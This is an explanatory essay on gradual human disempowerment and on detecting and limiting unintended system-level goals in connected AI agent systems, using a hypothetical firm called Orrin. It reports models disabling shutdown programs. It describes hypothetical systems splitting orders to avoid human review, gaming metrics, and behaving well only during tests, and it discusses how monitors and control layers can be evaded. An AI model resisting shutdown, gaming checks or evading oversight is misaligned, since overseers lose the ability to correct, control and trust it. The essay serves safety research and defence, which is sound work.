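*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a society's institutions have served people partly because they needed people to take part. If AI removes that need, the institutions could drift away from human interests without anyone deciding that they should.

Firms have needed workers, and wages have let those workers buy what firms produce. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, people lose both their wages and their influence over what firms produce.

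Culture has depended on people to create and pass it on. Beliefs that ruined their followers tended to die out, because they depended on those followers being alive and working. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical response, calls this a great point. Once AI produces most of what people read and watch, and does most of the work, harmful beliefs could spread without weakening the economy that supports them.

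States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who could all refuse to cooperate. A government that gets its revenue from AI firms, and uses AI for its administration and policing, has less reason to keep citizens content. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this argument but summarises its political end point as a bureaucracy that works well and has no mechanism for democratic participation.

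Each of these changes can speed up the others. If firms run largely by AI pay most of a country's taxes, the government has a reason to write rules that suit them. Those rules would help them take business from firms that employ more people, and the workers who lose their jobs would have less money for political parties, newspapers and lawsuits. If AI also writes most political commentary, fewer voters may see a problem, and the government can favor the AI firms even more. A remedy in one area can fail because of changes in the others. A tax on AI firms, for example, would help displaced workers only if the government still answered to those workers.

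People could lose their influence even if every AI system in the country did what its owner asked, with no system-level goal and no hidden cooperation. A mathematical result that ruled out collective agency would therefore give no reassurance about this risk.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and AI. In the model, trade meets people's needs only while the AI's dependence on them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that people need 30%, the AI's dependence is worth 25%, and it would lose 10% in a conflict. The total is 35%, so trade meets their needs. If the dependence falls to 15%, the total is 25% and trade no longer does. Economic growth doesn't help by itself, because an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to share the gains.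 Laws would help if they still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage.

The model assumes an AI that is indifferent to people and wants what they have, which is more pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires. But it shows that it matters who depends on whom. Orrin's reliance on its components makes them hard to remove, but its staff have some leverage as long as the components need them for signatures or warehouse work. Integration tends to make the firm rely more on the components and the components rely less on the staff.

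### Processes that outlast their participants

Competition can keep integration going even when managers dislike where it is heading. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote about this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He calls a process robust if it recovers when someone disturbs it, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter who carries out which step.

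Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone. He suspects that aligning or shutting down a single AI system or company could fail for a similar reason.

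He applies the idea to an imagined future economy called the production web. Companies automate management before engineering in one version of the story, and after it in another. Either way, companies that automate less fall behind, and the most automated ones increasingly trade with one another. They sell people an abundance of cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that they do harm. In a third version, governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing, but some countries regulate loosely to attract business, and stricter ones have to follow or lose influence. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and "the people depending on them to survive".

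Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that replaces slow producers, whoever they are. He advises against treating such a process as an agent because he thinks this would confuse more than it helps. The process does resemble a system-level goal in one way, because the same outcome returns after a disturbance. No participant chose this outcome, since every board might prefer a slower pace if the others would agree to it. But the pressure comes from incentives, so inspecting the AI systems wouldn't reveal it.

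Other alignment researchers have asked why a company would keep producing at its shareholders' expense if its AI really served them, since an AI chief executive could meet with the board and explain what was happening. Critch answers that the board may have told the AI to stop holding such meetings because they slow the company down. The AI would then be following its instructions, and the failure would be that the boards of different companies could not agree to slow down together.

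The dispute depends largely on how much it costs to keep people involved. If human oversight costs a company a thousandth of its revenue, hardly any competitor could exploit the difference, but many could if it costs a fifth. Critch's critics think the long-run cost is tiny. Critch agrees, but thinks that companies with no aim except growth could get far ahead early on. The production web is a fictional scenario, so it can't settle the disagreement.

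### Getting what one can measure

A badly chosen target can also lead to an outcome that nobody chose, as Christiano describes in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Goals that can be measured over short periods are easier to pursue, because one can try many strategies and keep whatever works. A police force can reduce reported crime this way, but preventing crime is harder, and suppressing complaints also lowers the number of reports. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

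Orrin's target of keeping shortages under two per cent has this weakness. The system might learn to drop slow-selling parts from the catalogue, because a part that Orrin doesn't list can't run short. Recorded shortages would fall while plumbers who wanted those parts went elsewhere. Each new rule against this kind of behaviour would help for a while. If the director forbade unapproved changes to the catalogue, for example, the system might then start quoting longer delivery times so that fewer orders counted as late.

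Christiano expects such repairs to become too complicated for people, who would hand them to AI as well. The AI would judge its success by some other measurement. People would really be getting richer for a while, and experts would reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. There might never be a moment when most people agreed that something was.

In Christiano's account, people choose the measure but not the consequences of pursuing it so hard. In Critch's account, the pressure comes from competition. Even a monopoly could make the mistake Christiano describes, and competitive pressure could still affect companies with excellent measures.

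In a later interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course. He imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. It would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to go back. "Almost all of the people doing anything in the world" would oppose going back, he said, and most of those "people" would be AI systems. The invented removal costs at Orrin don't include this kind of opposition, because the components there don't resist removal.

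### From advice to reliance

Even a system that can only give advice can gain influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that such a system becomes an actor "at the rate its user stops second-guessing it". Suppose Orrin's purchasing agent could only recommend orders and made 50 recommendations a week. If the purchasing manager accepted 10 a week without checking in her first month and 48 a week a year later, the agent's influence would have grown almost fivefold, with no change to its software or permissions. A safety check before launch might correctly find that no single recommendation could do much harm, but it would miss this growth, which comes from the agent's record of good advice.

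*The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about an AI that must respect a person's welfare but prefers that the person have less power to override it. The AI's best strategy can be to leave people with formal authority but little real influence. This result does not require a harmful final goal, or the competition among many systems that Kulveit and colleagues rely on. Both papers derive their results from assumptions about how AI and people behave, so they show that such an outcome is possible, not that it is common.

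Some evidence suggests that people check less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which isn't clearly a loss of control. The study also compared different people, and those who kept using the agent may have been more trusting from the start.

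A study of doctors at four centres in Poland gives better evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop suggests that regular use of the tool made the doctors worse at working without it. But the study wasn't randomized, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

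AI can also stop people from learning a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assistant didn't make programmers significantly faster either. A firm that wants to remove AI and go back to manual work needs new staff who can do the work, as well as old staff who remember how.

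In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones in which the AI might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential more highly than others. The study measured potential rather than actual harm, but the ratings are a reason to doubt that customers will demand AI that protects their independence.

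Most evidence about overriding AI concerns resistance by a model rather than dependence on it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program, up to 97% of the time in certain versions of the test. The researchers could still stop the models by other means.

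These studies support the early steps of the argument, that people delegate more with experience and can lose skills they stop using. They don't show the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They follow individuals over hours or months, and in every case people could have stopped using the AI. None follows an organisation that tried to correct a connected system and found it impractical. Nobody has yet measured how much harder it becomes to remove AI as firms connect more components, which is the step that matters most at Orrin.

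### Who keeps the power

Many critics reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, similarly argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

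Defenders of the hypothesis answer that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, so relying on them makes citizens more dependent on the state just as the state stops needing its citizens. They also doubt that people with formal power will keep actual control. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how they spend it.

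The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks. English kings lost their power partly through open conflict, not only through gradual, unnoticed changes. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs had good reason to give way. This history suggests that people who hold formal power notice when they are losing it and fight back. But formal power is of limited use without practical knowledge. Orrin's owners could replace the whole board in an afternoon, but the new directors would still need someone or something to buy the valves.

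*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds it more plausible that a few people would gain extreme power than that everyone would lose it. It guesses that, if researchers solve alignment, total disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Most people would still lose power if it became that concentrated. Chin and colleagues point out that a government can strengthen its own control at the expense of its citizens', but that several parties can also lose control at once. They think such simultaneous failures are less likely in systems made up of people, who are less likely to all fail in the same way.

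A stronger objection is that good AI could warn people in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that only a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. With truthful, highly capable AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power and would have selfish reasons to prevent it. The same AI could help them reach agreements and improve alignment further.

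Whether this works depends partly on whom the AI serves. An orchestrator that follows Orrin's policies might refuse to help the director get around them, even if those policies kept her from correcting it. It also depends on competition. Suppose two rival teams each ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible within a week, and one adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. Defenders of the hypothesis expect the team without the condition to win, after which its people might no longer be in charge of anything. Critics reply that a team loses almost nothing by getting a warning, and that leaders who care about power won't give it up for a small advantage.

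The critics seem right that at least some leaders would ask for advice and get it, but it's less clear that they would act on it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself describes how warnings could fail. In its scenario, about twenty companies compete to sell AI, most customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and those who want the truth become a shrinking minority. The high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study make this scenario somewhat more believable.

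Jedlička objects that such accounts treat society as passive. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as strikes, new laws and political movements. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI, and Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ, which makes a single global outcome less likely.

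His historical examples support both sides. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but the direct effect of their revolt was short-lived. He also describes how early choices can become difficult to reverse, as when Britain settled on a standard railway gauge in 1846. Resistance may be likely, but to work it has to come before the change becomes too hard to reverse.

Companies have often reversed automation when it disappointed them. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and in 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again. This is good evidence that delegation to AI needn't be permanent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that people will understand gradual problems better as they develop and can respond then, with help from AI.

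Klarna could change course because plenty of people still knew how to answer customers' questions, and because it was dealing with one fairly separate task. Waiting for better evidence is sensible under those conditions. It is riskier at a firm like Orrin, where acting gets harder as the managers wait, unless the firm deliberately keeps components easy to remove. If the managers become sure that the shared memory is causing a problem only after the ninth component relies on it, they will have a good business reason to leave it running even though they know exactly what is wrong.

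## Detecting a system-level goal

Orrin's managers need to find out about a strange goal early, while only a few components rely on the shared memory. Testing each component separately can miss such a goal.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that shows why. Four agents had short arithmetic problems to solve and a place to store notes, which the instructions presented to each agent as its own scratch space. The agents weren't told that others existed, but two of them each needed a number that the other was computing. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the result by the digit sum of 659838, a number it didn't have. The second agent had 659838 and needed the digit sum of 861298. Someone who tested the first agent alone would see it store 34, check its notes,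 find only its own entry and fail. When both agents ran, each found the other's entry, and both submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326.

Testing each component in more situations only partly solves this. If each of Orrin's five components can face 20 kinds of situation, testing them separately takes 100 tests, but testing every combination would take 20⁵ = 3.2 million. The alternative is to test the system as a whole.

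### Disturbing the system to see what it restores

Orrin's managers can block one way the system reaches an outcome and see whether it finds another. For this test, they need an outcome to watch, a record of normal behaviour, a change they can make, and a prediction written down beforehand. They also need an unchanged copy of the system for comparison, because orders might shrink every January even without the change.

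The managers suspect that the system has a goal of keeping the number of orders that reach the purchasing manager low. Suppose 4% reach him or her, because the system splits large orders into small ones. On one copy of the system, the managers make the reviewer add up each supplier's orders over a week before it decides whether to refer them. Splitting orders no longer avoids referral, and the share that reaches the purchasing manager rises to 20%. If the share falls to 6% over the next eight weeks because the system has started to spread its purchases over more suppliers, it has reversed (20 − 6)/(20 − 4) = 87.5% of the increase by a different method.

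That wouldn't prove that the system is avoiding people, because it might only be avoiding delay. On another copy, the managers therefore make a second change at the same time. They give the purchasing manager enough help to answer every referral within minutes, and they stop counting her review time when the orchestrator records which plans finished on time. This changes the reward as well as the route. The possible explanations now lead to different predictions for the share of orders that reaches her after eight weeks:

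| Explanation | Orders added up by supplier | Orders added up, and human review made fast |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of splitting orders | Stays near 20% | Stays near 20% |
| A goal of finishing quickly | Falls | Stays near 20% |
| A goal of avoiding people | Falls | Falls |

If the share falls on both copies, the managers still need to find out whether the goal belongs to one component or to the whole system. They can replace the components one at a time and repeat the test. They should clear the shared memory in some of these runs, since a new component might learn the old behaviour from the notes. A system-level goal is more likely if no component avoids people when it works alone, but the connected system does, even when the orchestrator uses a different model.

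Some results would count against a system-level goal. If the share stayed near 20% on the first copy, a habit would be the simpler explanation. If the purchasing agent found the same way around the rule while working alone with an empty memory, the goal would belong to that agent.

The test can also give false positives and false negatives. Systems often recover because they are doing their job, as when the purchasing agent replaces a supplier that has closed, so the tested outcome must be one that nobody asked for and that doesn't follow from anything they did ask for. A system with a real goal may fail to recover because it has no other way to reach the goal, or because eight weeks is too short for it to learn one.

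Abrahamsson and colleagues ran interventions of this kind on real language models. When they gave each agent a private store but changed nothing else, the number of runs in which both partners got the right answer fell from 49 out of 50 to none. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and saw a fall from 47 to none. In another test, they removed an ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting", and the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries fell from 50 out of 50 to one. These results show convincingly what the coordination depended on, but they aren't evidence of a new goal. Each agent was only trying to answer the question it had received, and the private stores left it no other way to reach the answer.

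### Putting a number on goal-directedness

A measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

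To calculate it, one needs the system's decisions, the options for each decision, and a utility function that represents the suspected goal. One then imagines a range of model agents that pursue this goal with different degrees of skill but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, a model agent chooses option *d* with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility of *d*). With *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and with a very large *β* it nearly always chooses the best option. MEG uses the value of *β* that best predicts the real system:

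MEG = max over *β* of E[log *p*ᵦ(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of options, *p*ᵦ(*d*) is the probability the model agent assigns to the choice the system made, and E is the average over the system's choices. For several decisions, one adds up the terms in the brackets.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model agent also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

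Orrin could use the same calculation to tell a habit from a goal. Each week, the managers would toss a coin to choose between two referral rules and tell the system which one applies. Under one rule, a person reviews large orders, so splitting an order avoids review. Under the other, a person reviews several orders placed with one supplier on the same day, so a single large order avoids review. A system that always splits its orders avoids review half the time, and its MEG for the goal of avoiding review is 0. A system that adapts to the rule and avoids review 95% of the time has an MEG of 0.49.

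The result depends heavily on what the managers choose to measure. If they tested for a goal of placing small orders, the system that always splits orders would get the maximum score, because anything that always acts the same way can be predicted perfectly by assuming it wants to act that way. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If the managers left out the outcome the system really pursues, the score could be misleadingly low.

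*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proves that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. Orrin's managers could therefore find signs of an end-of-year goal in what the system does this week, though they couldn't tell from the score whether this week's outcome was the goal itself or a step towards it.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on single agents in a small grid, where each had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The score fell when they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the target larger, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. They warn that the calculation may be impractical for complex systems, and that it requires running different policies in the system's environment, not just reading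 its records. The formula covers several decisions, so one could in principle apply it to decisions made by different components and compare that score with each component's own. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* suggests combining its theory with measures of individual agents' goal-directedness in a similar way, but doesn't try it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition behind MEG and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The choice of variables strongly affects the measurement, which supports this argument. However, Orrin's test still has a definite answer once the managers have fixed the two referral rules and the outcome.

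### Information that only the group carries

Another method needs only a record of what each component did. It looks for *synergy*, which is information about an outcome that several sources carry together but not separately.

Suppose two of Orrin's components each flag about half of all orders, at random and independently. An order goes to a person if exactly one of them flags it, a rule programmers call exclusive-or.

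| Forecaster's flag | Reviewer's flag | Goes to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The forecaster's flag alone doesn't help predict whether the order will go to a person, so it carries 0 bits about the result. The same is true of the reviewer's flag. Together, the two flags determine the result and carry 1 bit, all of which is synergy. If the flags had always matched and each had determined the result, each would have carried the same 1 bit, which is called *redundancy*.

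Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

For the two flags this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1. The rule has the maximum possible synergy but no goal. Synergy therefore indicates that a group's behaviour depends on how its members combine, so it is a reason to look for a system-level goal but not evidence of one.

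Christoph Riedl had already looked for synergy in groups of language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In each group, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all react in the same way have trouble with this game. If the target is 430 and every agent says 40, the total of 400 is too low, but if they all then add 10, the new total of 500 is too high. To succeed, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

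Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. The first used plain instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality traits. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

His main test compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual agents' guesses do:

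score = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, *t* is the round, and *I* is the information that one quantity carries about another. A score above zero suggests synergy. Riedl also shuffled the records to break the links between agents, and checked how often the shuffled records scored as high as the real ones. The test can miss synergy when several agents carry the same information, because it subtracts that information once for each of them.

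He found evidence of synergy in all three conditions. But sets of three agents carried reliable information about the group's next error only in the third condition, which suggests that those groups had settled into a stable way of working together. Their members also took on more distinct roles. Yet the three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Three of the four other models he tried gave similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting.

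This is good evidence that a prompt can change how closely a group of agents works together, but much weaker evidence about goals that nobody chose, because Riedl had told every agent to help the group hit the target. The plain groups also showed synergy without stable coordination, so synergy alone is little evidence of purpose.

A more serious problem for a firm like Orrin, with only one system to test, is that the main test could hardly pick out any particular group. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a result that would be significant at the usual 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The strong evidence came from combining hundreds of groups.

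Riedl and Rosas describe further limits. The number of terms in a full decomposition grows so quickly that the calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources. Orrin's five components and shared memory make six. Simpler versions that cover only pairs or triplets can miss patterns involving more components. The theory also doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, or how far ahead to predict it. Perfectly synchronised copies of one model would show redundancy instead of synergy, even if they shared a dangerous goal. A synergy test would therefore be a poor way to detect a bias common to all of Orrin's components.

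*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with people on the same game. It suggests how a synergy test could raise a false alarm, although it doesn't measure synergy itself. When players learned the exact size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average in the next round, while groups of models corrected about 139%. A total that was 20 too high would end up about 5 too high with people and 8 too low with models. In the larger groups, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, but no model did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be steadier. Swings between too high and too low tie each round's total to the previous one without any useful teamwork, and Riedl suspects that they explain a small apparent gain from triplets in his plain groups.

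### Mapping who decides

An organisation's records can show where control is building up. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) separates four things one could map: who may hand work to whom, who receives each result, what rule picks the next step, and who may change shared records. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) represents an organisation of agents as a network, with different kinds of link for assigning, delegating, supervising and checking work.

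At Orrin, the managers would get a useful map from last month's logs rather than the vendor's diagram. Suppose the logs cover 1,000 orders. The reviewer handled 960 of them, and in 900 cases the purchasing agent first read a note in the shared memory. Either the reviewer or the shared memory could be the controlling layer. But every order also went through the firm's email software, which has no influence on what is ordered, so being involved in most orders isn't enough to show control. To test whether the notes affect the orders, the managers would have to change some notes and see whether the orders changed too.

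They should also count how often a person's decision changes the result. Suppose the purchasing manager saw 40 of the 1,000 orders and changed five. She overruled the system in one of every eight orders she saw, but if it later placed four of those five orders anyway, in smaller pieces, she changed the outcome of only one order in 1,000. Nobody seems to have published this kind of count for a working agent system. Anthropic's figures on how often people interrupt Claude Code come close, but an interruption doesn't always change what gets done.

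*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three real programming tools under 13 configurations. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, it identified the smallest sets of participants who could bring it about. In OpenAI's Codex, the Full Access mode increased the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it raised the share that the AI assistant could bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

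Two other Codex modes looked identical by this measure because 279 outcomes needed two participants in both. The second participant was the user in one mode and an AI reviewer in the other. Counting the approvals an action needs therefore doesn't show whether a person is involved. Orrin's count wouldn't have changed when the automated reviewer took over most of the purchasing manager's approvals. The names of modes can also mislead. Another tool, OpenCode, has planning and building modes, but Chen and colleagues found that exactly the same 537 outcomes were possible in both.

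Other studies measure how agents divide the work. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied how much five agents decided for themselves and how much a central controller decided. They compared the agents' shares of the activity using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two divisions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If two agents used to share work equally and now split it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.15. The type of task and the agents' stored experience affected the division of work more than the amount of delegation did. A rise in one component's share at Orrin might therefore mean only that the firm had started selling different parts.

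Concentration can also be a sign that the models are weak. In the simulated company in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026), some less capable models gave most of the work to a few of the 11 roles, although the software let them spread it more widely. An expert had drawn up a reference division of work for comparison. Orrin would need a similar baseline, such as its records from before it connected the components.

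The use of shared memory is also hard to interpret. Abrahamsson and colleagues counted how often agents read entries that others had written. In one version of their experiment, GPT-5 Nano agents did this in 17 of 50 runs, but mostly because two agents happened to choose the same name for a note. None of the 50 runs ended with both partners getting the right answer. In another run, an agent read a number that another had left under the same name, recognised that it was wrong for its own task, and submitted its own answer. A log of reads and writes would have recorded contact between agents in all these cases, but not whether the contact affected anything.

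These measures can tell managers where to intervene and how much human attention is left, but none of them identifies a goal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) connects the limit on human attention to *span of control*, the number of subordinates that one manager can supervise. In human organisations this number depends on the task, so there is probably no single safe number of orders per reviewer.

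### How far the tests can be trusted

Nobody appears to have found an unintended system-level goal in a deployed AI system with any of these methods. This is only weak evidence that such goals are rare, because hardly anyone has looked. The studies of goals and synergy used simulated voters, small grids and number games, and the study of real programming tools measured authority instead. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) uses an archive of posts from Moltbook, the social network for agents. It measures the overhead of coordination, among other things, but not whether the population has a goal. In July 2026, people noticed OpenAI's agents through security alerts, an outage and a break-in, not a test for collective goals.

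If system-level goals are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose that five out of 1,000 connected systems have such a goal, and that a test detects 80% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It will find four real cases and raise about 50 false alarms, so about 7% of alarms will be correct. Repeating the test on the flagged systems would leave about three real cases and two or three false ones if the errors are independent. They may not be, because the same cause can produce a false alarm both times. For example, if orders shrink because customers are buying less, they will shrink again in the second test.

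Watching many outcomes makes this worse. A firm that checks 100 unrelated measures at the 5% level should expect about five alarms even if nothing is wrong, so managers have another reason to write down the suspected goal before they test for it.

The cost of testing varies widely. The second researcher in Abrahamsson's team paid $43.60 to run 16 sets of 50 trials, or about five cents a trial, because the agents had only a few steps to take. A realistic copy of Orrin would need simulated suppliers, months of notes and many variations. There are 31 ways to replace one or more of five components, and more than a million if there are 20. Testing the live system avoids the need for a copy, but every blocked route could delay real orders, and the delays become more expensive as the firm comes to depend on the system.

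The necessary records may also belong to different companies. In the exclusive-or example, suppose Orrin has the record of one flag and a supplier has the record of the other. Each would analyse its own data, correctly find 0 bits, and conclude that its component had nothing to do with the result. They would see the pattern only by combining the records, but firms have good commercial reasons not to show each other their orders and prices. Agreeing to share the records might not be enough. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration* points out that teams whose agents work across services need common identities, permissions and formats for evidence.

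Finally, a system may behave differently during a test, even if it isn't deceptive. Removing one ordinary sentence from the instructions stopped nearly all coordination among the GPT-6 Astra agents, so a test whose instructions differ slightly from those in daily use could give the wrong result. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that two almost identical systems can get very different MEG scores if one early choice takes them into different situations. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. For Orrin, this could mean checking whether a copy predicts next month's orders before trusting what it does under a new rule.

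A component might also recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Small, unannounced changes to the live system would be harder to recognise than a special test environment. But even components that can't recognise a test could learn to pass it. If the managers cancel plans that fail the test and the orchestrator reuses the rest, it will increasingly use plans that the test doesn't catch. The managers could reduce this risk by keeping the results out of the shared memory and changing the test from time to time, though the orchestrator would still have a record of the cancelled plans.

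## Preventing or reversing integration

Orrin's managers may never be sure whether their system has a strange goal, so they might prefer to limit the effects any such goal could have. They can restrict how the components connect and keep each one easy to remove.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes something similar for whole economies of AI agents. The plan starts from the patchwork hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of more limited agents.

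Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent plans the job, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The planner then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone. They expect such networks to grow because the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised models and software that routes work among them. Common standards for connecting agents make these networks easier to build.

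General ability might build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone adds a better orchestrator. People might not notice, because there would be no single product to test. People could even be part of the network, doing narrow tasks while it sets the objectives.

The hypothesis looks weaker now than it did in December 2025. It relied partly on the limits of single agents, and Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A firm with one agent that capable has less need for a patchwork. But the proposed defences don't depend on the hypothesis, because very capable agents will interact too.

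### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues imagine agents trading services inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which people control every connection to the outside. They propose four layers of protection:

| Layer | What it requires | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled connections, identities, permissions tied to roles, fees for costs imposed on others, automatic halts | Harmful group behaviour among agents that seem safe alone |
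| Baseline agent safety | Alignment, resistance to attack, and a reliable way to stop each agent | A single faulty or hijacked agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking, trained human overseers, simulated attacks, tools for tracing causes | New behaviour that the rules didn't anticipate |
| Regulation | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | Harm that nobody answers for, and groups that become too powerful |

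Under the market rules, an agent that filled a shared database with text 95% redundant with existing entries would pay a high fee, because redundant text makes the database less accurate for everyone else. If activity surged, circuit breakers would slow or pause the agents until someone found the cause. Firewalls would require an agent that runs code to go through a slow, monitored gateway to call one that has access to data.

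The monitors would use secret, changing thresholds, because agents could learn to stay just below a fixed one, as Orrin's shrinking orders did. Stopping an agent would also mean stopping any work it had passed to others, so the sandbox would need a record of every delegation.

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any layer to be enough alone. They rely on the layers failing for largely unrelated reasons, and most of the combined protection depends on this assumption. If each layer independently missed 20% of dangerous events, all four would miss only 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. But if one cause, such as a blind spot in a model that every layer uses, defeated all four in 5% of cases, at least 5% would get through.

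The plan also has a conflict between safety and usefulness. Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so could also let them do harm. Tomašev and colleagues want people to check important outputs, but acknowledge that a capable network could produce too many for people to check. They also warn that powerful people, or the network itself, could take over the central controls. Many of the measures are still undeveloped, and the paper is mainly a call for research on them.

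### Six ways to loosen a connected system

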